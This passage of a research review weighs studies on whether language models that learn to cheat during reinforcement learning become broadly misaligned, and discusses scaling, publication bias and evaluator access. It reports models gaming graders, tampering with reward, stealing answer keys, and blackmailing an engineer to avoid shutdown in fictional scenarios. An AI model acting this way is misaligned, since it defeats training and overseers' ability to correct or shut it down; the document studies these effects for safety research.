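| Earlier safety training | Apparently little: a short warm-up on coding transcripts | SFT only for OLMo, full post-training for GPT-OSS | Full post-training |
| Source of the cheats | Documents or prompt | Documents, prompt or both | The model's own attempts |
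| Ordinary text mixed with documents | Several proportions, up to 99% | None | No documents |
| Environments | Production coding tasks | Programming problems with three cheats | Varied coding tasks with many cheats |
| Penalty for drifting | – | 0, 0.005 or 0.02 with prompts, 0 with documents | 0 |
| Runs | – | 12 combinations of model and penalty with prompts, two seeds per model with documents | Apparently one main run per model |
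| Wider misalignment | Strong | Inconsistent | Almost none |

Anthropic's study differs from each of the others in at least the model, the environments and the earlier training, so no comparison with it can show which difference matters.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B, as did AISI, and their results on that model nearly agree. In AISI's prompted runs, GPT-OSS 120B was barely more misaligned than the baseline. Most of the misalignment AISI found was in OLMo, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not train. The agreement on GPT-OSS 120B deserves less weight because AISI could not get the model to cheat consistently, and because the two groups used different environments and hints.

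Models compared within AISI's study differ in fewer ways. Because of a configuration mistake, AISI also trained some models with both the documents and the prompt describing the cheats. With both, OLMo 7B scored 10.1% and 14.8%, compared with 4.0% with the prompt alone. OLMo 32B scored 5.6% with both and 6.4% with the prompt alone. The documents therefore seem to matter for the smaller model, but the models' earlier training also differed. The prompt-only models started from Ai2's own SFT checkpoints, while the others started from the base model and went through AISI's much shorter SFT stage.

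### Can any of these differences explain the results?

The effect may depend on the starting model. Claude may associate cheating with wrongdoing more strongly than open models do, or it may have a more stable sense of who it is. Either would make it easier for a model to conclude from its own cheating that it is bad. Golechha and colleagues suggest both explanations but didn't test either one. A newer Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a Claude model can learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. The researchers trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments that they knew to be flawed. The model attacked outside computer systems in simulations to steal an answer key, and it tampered with its own reward. But where no grader was apparent and misbehaviour could not earn a high reward, it appeared aligned,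 and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage.

This result is closer to Yudelson and Ivanov's than to Anthropic's first study. Yudelson and Ivanov's models also changed most on tests where the scoring was easy to see or guess, although their misbehaviour was much milder. "Wider misalignment" may therefore cover two separate byproducts: a general willingness to do harm, and a drive to score well that causes harm only when there is a score to pursue. Tests of character would miss the second. OpenAI also found no misaligned persona in its o3 run, though that run involved very little successful cheating.

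**Earlier safety training.** The three studies tended to find less misalignment in models with more complete post-training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, gives some support to safety training as the explanation, because reinforcement learning caused stronger misalignment in models trained only to be helpful than in safety-trained ones. In the same paper, GPT-4o scored 0% on the main misalignment test after fine-tuning on examples of cheating. But an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active, so the test may have missed a smaller change.

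Full post-training does not always prevent the effect. Jose and Stastny used Meta's finished chat model Llama 3.3 70B and described the cheats in the prompt. Over five runs, learning to cheat raised the model's average misalignment, and inoculation prompting prevented the rise. However, most of the increase came from the test with a monitor. Without that test, the average misalignment score rose only from 0.265 to 0.298 on a scale from 0 to 1.

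A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post proposed a related explanation, that emergent misalignment is less likely in models that already reason in writing. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS had gone through both reasoning training and safety training, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. Researchers could help separate them by running the same flawed reinforcement learning on OLMo's published checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and on the finished model, with and without reasoning.

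**Documents about cheating** are not necessary for misalignment to appear, because Anthropic and AISI both found some in the prompted setting. But a description of the cheats in the prompt may have a similar effect, by leading the model to treat cheating as a recognisable kind of behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov's models received neither the documents nor such a description.

Jose and Stastny provide causal evidence that training a model on documents before reinforcement learning can connect cheating with an unrelated trait. They trained Llama on documents claiming that models that cheat tend to judge the morality of actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, that model made such judgements much more often, whereas the original Llama barely changed when it learned to cheat.

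Removing the connection between cheating and misalignment proved harder. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as helpful and aligned. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned than the original model. Excluding the monitor test, its misalignment score rose from 0.298 to 0.432. With the cheats disabled, the score reached only 0.334, so most of the rise came from cheating rather than from reinforcement learning in general. If this holds for other models, a developer could publish or buy text that leaves a model's stated opinions looking safe but changes how later training affects it.

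The documents can also cause misalignment directly, which might explain why AISI saw a rise in misalignment before reinforcement learning and Anthropic did not. Anthropic chose a mix that was 99% ordinary text, while AISI trained its models only on the documents. But when Jose and Stastny raised the share of ordinary text from 50% to 90% and 99%, misalignment before reinforcement learning increased slightly, so dilution alone does not solve the problem, at least for their documents and model.

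Golechha and colleagues suspect that the three cheats in AISI's training environments were too easy to memorise, and a model that has memorised a trick may learn nothing general about itself. A reader of their post found some support for this by deleting all of a trained model's reasoning; the model still cheated in 20 out of 20 samples. If the suspicion is right, more varied cheats should cause more misalignment, but Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied cheats and found less. They suggest that variety teaches a model a set of separate tricks instead of a single identity as a cheat, though they find this hard to tell apart from the effect of insufficient training. Anthropic's first study is also a problem for their explanation if its production tasks were at least as varied, as they assume.

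The number of tasks that accept the same cheat may still affect how readily a model learns it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a check that accepted one wrong answer for each. Because the problems share the network's weights, accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The average chance that a rewarded answer was wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, but ended at 16% when the same wrong answer worked on all of them, though with wide variation between seeds. This could help explain why some studies produce more cheating than others, but Li and colleagues did not test whether cheating leads to wider misalignment.

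In AISI's runs, a higher penalty for drifting sometimes led OLMo to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. Golechha and colleagues thought this might weaken emergent misalignment. But Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty and found almost no emergent misalignment, so the penalty cannot explain their result. In AISI's table, OLMo 7B scored 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it.

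Chance may explain some differences between models. *Research note on negated reward hacking* (2026) describes a small informal experiment in which Qwen3 30B received the same document training with two seeds. Its misalignment scores were 0.062 and 0.142, compared with 0.023 before this training. The gap between the seeds is larger than most of the effects AISI measured.

A permutation test shows how many runs a study needs. It asks how often a random division of the runs into two groups would separate their scores as clearly as the real division does. With *n* runs in one group and *m* in the other, the number of possible divisions is

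(*n* + *m*)! / (*n*! *m*!).

The nine runs that Jose and Stastny compared can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, so a perfect separation gives *p* = 1/126, or 0.008. With two runs in each group, there are only six possible divisions. Two of them would give a perfect separation in one direction or the other, so *p* cannot fall below 0.33. AISI's document setting had two seeds per model. Its statistically significant results can therefore show that particular trained models differ, but they are weak evidence that retraining with new seeds would give the same difference.

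The results don't support the claim that learning to cheat makes every developer's models broadly misaligned. But the effect appeared in milder form in OLMo and Llama, so it isn't unique to Anthropic's models. Chance, safety training and the text used to train the models before reinforcement learning could all plausibly explain the differences. The penalty and the variety of the cheats explain less.

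### Failed attempts that nobody published

The published studies may also overstate how often the effect occurs. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several groups, some of them before Anthropic's paper, had tried to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to cheat, but had failed and not published their attempts.

Suppose a share *q* of all attempts succeeds, and researchers publish a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. The share of successes among published attempts is then

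*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

If one attempt in five succeeds, and researchers publish 90% of successes but only 10% of failures, 69% of the published attempts will be successes. A reader would conclude that the effect usually appears, even though it appears in only 20% of attempts.

The comment is weak evidence by itself. It doesn't give the number of attempts, models or methods, and some of the models may never have learned to cheat, in which case they provide no evidence about what cheating leads to. Publication bias cannot explain the results of the controls in Anthropic's study. If preventing the cheating or presenting it as acceptable removes the misalignment, the effect is real in those models, however rare it may be elsewhere.

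Anthropic's paper has probably reduced publication bias, because a failure to reproduce a well-known result is worth publishing. But researchers can also select results within a study. AISI changed its tasks, model sizes and prompts partly to find stronger misalignment, highlighted its most affected runs and picked a checkpoint just after cheating peaked in most of them, so its highest scores are a poor estimate of the typical effect. Yudelson and Ivanov also searched for misalignment and did not find it, which makes their negative result more convincing than a single failed run would be. Researchers could avoid both problems by announcing the models, seeds, checkpoints and tests before training and then publishing every run.

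## Do findings on open models hold for the largest closed ones?

Nearly all the experiments that followed a behaviour through successive training stages used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The leading closed models are probably much larger. Their developers publish neither the training data nor the checkpoints between stages, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on these models.

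There is good reason to expect some of the results to transfer. Closed developers use broadly the same stages and algorithms, and experiments on open models can identify causes that comparisons of finished products can't. For example, Blank and colleagues showed that the choice of preference pairs made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, and the mathematics of DPO that predicts such an effect doesn't include the model's size. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, also mentioned tests more often as its reinforcement learning went on, just as OLMo 3 did.

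But closed developers' recipes differ in ways that could change the results. OLMo 3 learned much of its behaviour by imitating models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. A company that trains the world's most capable model has no stronger model to imitate, though it may use its own earlier ones, so a habit like DeepSeek-R1's remarks about being tested might never reach its models in this way. Closed developers also do far more reinforcement learning, so an effect too small to notice in OLMo 3 could be large in their models. Post-training took only about nine of the 56 days that Ai2 needed to train the first 32-billion-parameter Think model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratories as rapidly expanding the amount and variety of their reinforcement learning.

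Most open experiments also trained each variant only once, so some of their results might not replicate in a second training run of the same small model, let alone in a large one.

### Why more small experiments are not enough

König and colleagues point out that researchers can get a reliable causal estimate for small models by training enough of them, but only a larger run can show whether the effect persists at a larger scale. Suppose a change to the DPO data lowers sycophancy by 20 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 14 points in one with 32 billion. If the benefit falls by another 6 points each time model size grows by the same factor, it disappears at about 1.1 trillion parameters. But if each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 4.2, so the benefit may not shrink at all. Further runs at these two sizes would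 make the trend more precise, but they could not show whether the effect changes abruptly at, say, 500 billion parameters.

Predictions about large models based on small ones have a mixed record. König and colleagues cite one team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Other teams found that the formulas used for such predictions hold only while the mix of pretraining data stays the same, or that small models become a poor guide to choosing data once other training settings change. Most of the formulas estimate how well a base model predicts text, which improves smoothly with size, but flattery and cheating may not change so smoothly.

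### Do effects keep their direction?

Some researchers have measured the same effect in models of different sizes from the same pipeline. In Heidari and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3 on honesty prompts, SFT was the only stage that clearly changed the rate of stated evaluation awareness in the same direction at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model would have expected DPO to lower the rate in the larger one too, and had little reason to expect the larger model's rate to rise during reinforcement learning.

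Results on sycophancy have been more stable. The penalty that Fel and colleagues added to DPO kept sycophancy near the SFT level in OLMo 3 models of both sizes. Huang and Cai found that, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, post-training largely determines which questions a model yields on. For six released models, they predicted how strongly an opposing opinion would affect the model's answer to each moral question. Using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85–98% of the remaining prediction error, compared with at most 44% for the best model from another post-training route and at most 15% for the base model.

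One measurement, however, depended on model size. Huang and Cai tried to improve their predictions by adding the internal activity of another model that was trained from the same base by a different route. This removed a further 26% of the error for OLMo 3 32B but at most 3% for OLMo 3 7B. A behavioural pattern can therefore persist across sizes while a method of detecting it from internal activity works much better at one size than another.

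The direction of an effect is less reliable across pipelines. SFT moved the scores of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 in the same direction on all three of Yang and colleagues' sycophancy tests, although the base models' scores are uncertain. On SycEval and ELEPHANT, preference training raised OLMo 3's scores but lowered those of Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The timing can also differ. OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its pattern of yielding during RLVR, whereas the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models had most of theirs by the end of DPO.

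The choice of teacher models explains at least part of the disagreement over preference training, so "DPO makes models sycophantic" is a poor prediction for a closed model. A better prediction would account for how sycophantic the sources of the model's preferred and rejected answers are, which only the developer can check.

### Controlled experiments at Anthropic

Researchers at a closed developer can take a training recipe based on the real one and change one part of it. Kutasov and colleagues did this at Anthropic to find out why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Models from other companies had done the same, so a shared cause was plausible. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic had pretrained these before it published the blackmail scenarios, so their pretraining data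 could not have included accounts of the test.

The researchers considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for abilities might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might have had a gap. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude's safety examples at the time were chats without tools, so when the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, probably including from science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

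Kutasov and colleagues also argue that training did not cause the problem, because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received no special preparation. But those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they can't show what reinforcement learning on coding or maths does. The second explanation therefore remains possible.

To close the gap, the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime:

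| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

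In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, without using tools. But the effect carried over to scenarios where Claude had to act. The model trained on this data also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other situations.

Training on scenarios like the test, by contrast, lowered the rate in the three scenarios but did not reduce misbehaviour in the separate automated audits. This change of recipe therefore did not remove the fault, by the standard that a behaviour must disappear on more than one test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This is weaker evidence because the two models differ in other ways.

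Another developer could easily copy the advice method but lose the benefit by missing one step. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. A developer who knew only that Anthropic trains on ethical advice might skip the rewriting and wrongly conclude that the result does not transfer.

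Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Training on the largest set lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a Haiku-sized model, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to the harmlessness tasks helped a little, even though the tasks didn't require the tools.

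If the researchers' explanation is right, blackmail had a shared cause, the text that every developer pretrains on, but changing the training recipe could still largely prevent it. They do not claim that the same methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, and they did not run controlled experiments on Anthropic's largest models. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it also changed other parts of its safety training.

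Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that other companies' base models may respond differently, and call for replication at other laboratories. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about the models' intended values before fine-tuning, and found that identical fine-tuning could then lead to different values. The code is public, so outside researchers could run the same experiment on OLMo 3.

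### What closed developers could release

Anthropic published these results without releasing Claude's weights. Any developer could likewise publish how often a model flatters, cheats or shows other faults after each training stage, along with the test settings and the number of runs. OpenAI did this for part of o3's reinforcement learning. These rates would show when a fault appears, but not which part of the training recipe causes it.

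To show which part of its training recipe causes a behavior, a developer could publish results from pairs of training runs that differ in one described change. For example, it could run the same reinforcement learning once with test files the model can edit and once with locked ones, then report both cheating rates without describing the rest of its recipe. Announcing the change and the evaluations beforehand would prevent it from publishing only the pairs that make it look good.

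Developers will consider some of this too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly, and says the company gives outside evaluators deep access instead. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

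An earlier project with METR shows how much redactions can hide. For about 11 weeks in 2026, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

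Readers can check little of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

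The project studied the pace of research, but evaluators could study the causes of behaviour under similar terms. A sycophancy score after each training stage would give rivals little help, so a developer would have less reason to redact it than details of what speeds up its research. Evaluators can also check a company's public statements against its internal records. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and other unpublished data, and METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. An evaluator could similarly confirm that a developer had published all its paired runs.

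An evaluator with access to several companies' models could also compare them under identical settings. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Comparing training stages would also require the checkpoints saved between stages. However, companies choose their own evaluators, which makes those evaluators less independent.

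### An experiment with two developers

Even scores from every training stage at two companies would not separate the effects of their base models from those of their post-training. An evaluator trusted by both companies could separate them by applying each company's post-training to each company's base model. Using older, medium-sized base models would reduce the cost and the commercial risk. Running each of the four combinations with three random seeds would take 12 post-training runs.

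Let *y*(A, B) be the average cheating rate when developer A's base model goes through developer B's post-training. The effect of using A's post-training instead of B's, averaged over both bases, is

½[*y*(A, A) − *y*(A, B) + *y*(B, A) − *y*(B, B)],

and the effect of using A's base instead of B's is

½[*y*(A, A) − *y*(B, A) + *y*(A, B) − *y*(B, B)].

The interaction measures how much the effect of post-training depends on the base:

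[*y*(A, A) − *y*(A, B)] − [*y*(B, A) − *y*(B, B)].

The table shows four invented outcomes, with each rate averaged over three seeds:

| | Post-training matters | Base matters | Combination matters | Common tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's base, A's post-training | 31% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| A's base, B's post-training | 6% | 31% | 5% | 28% |
| B's base, A's post-training | 29% | 7% | 6% | 31% |
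| B's base, B's post-training | 4% | 5% | 4% | 29% |
| Effect of post-training | +25 | 0 | +13.5 | +2 |
| Effect of base | +2 | +24 | +12.5 | −1 |
| Interaction | 0 | −4 | +23 | 0 |

If rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for each of the two effects and 11 for the interaction. Only the large values in the table would then be distinguishable from zero. In the third outcome, neither average effect describes what happened, because the model cheats often only when A's base goes through A's post-training. That could happen if A's training data include answers from another model built on A's base, since hidden traits pass more easily between models with the same starting weights.

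The evaluator would also have to measure ability. Developers fit their post-training to their own base models, for example by removing problems the model finds too easy, so a base model given another developer's post-training might cheat less only because it learned less. The base effect would be less certain than the margin suggests, because the seeds repeat only the post-training and each base would come from a single pretraining run. Repeating the experiment with larger models would test whether the effects depend on size.

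The fourth outcome would rule out a large difference between the two developers but would not show that capable models must cheat. Both bases may have learned the same habit from web text, both post-training recipes may use tasks with the same loophole, or the test may count honest behaviour as cheating. The two recipes might also lack the same remedy. For example, if the experiment had measured blackmail when neither company's safety training included agents, all four combinations might have had high rates, even though a few million tokens of well-written advice could have removed most of the behaviour. To distinguish these possibilities, the evaluator would need to add or remove one suspected ingredient in both recipes and retrain both bases.
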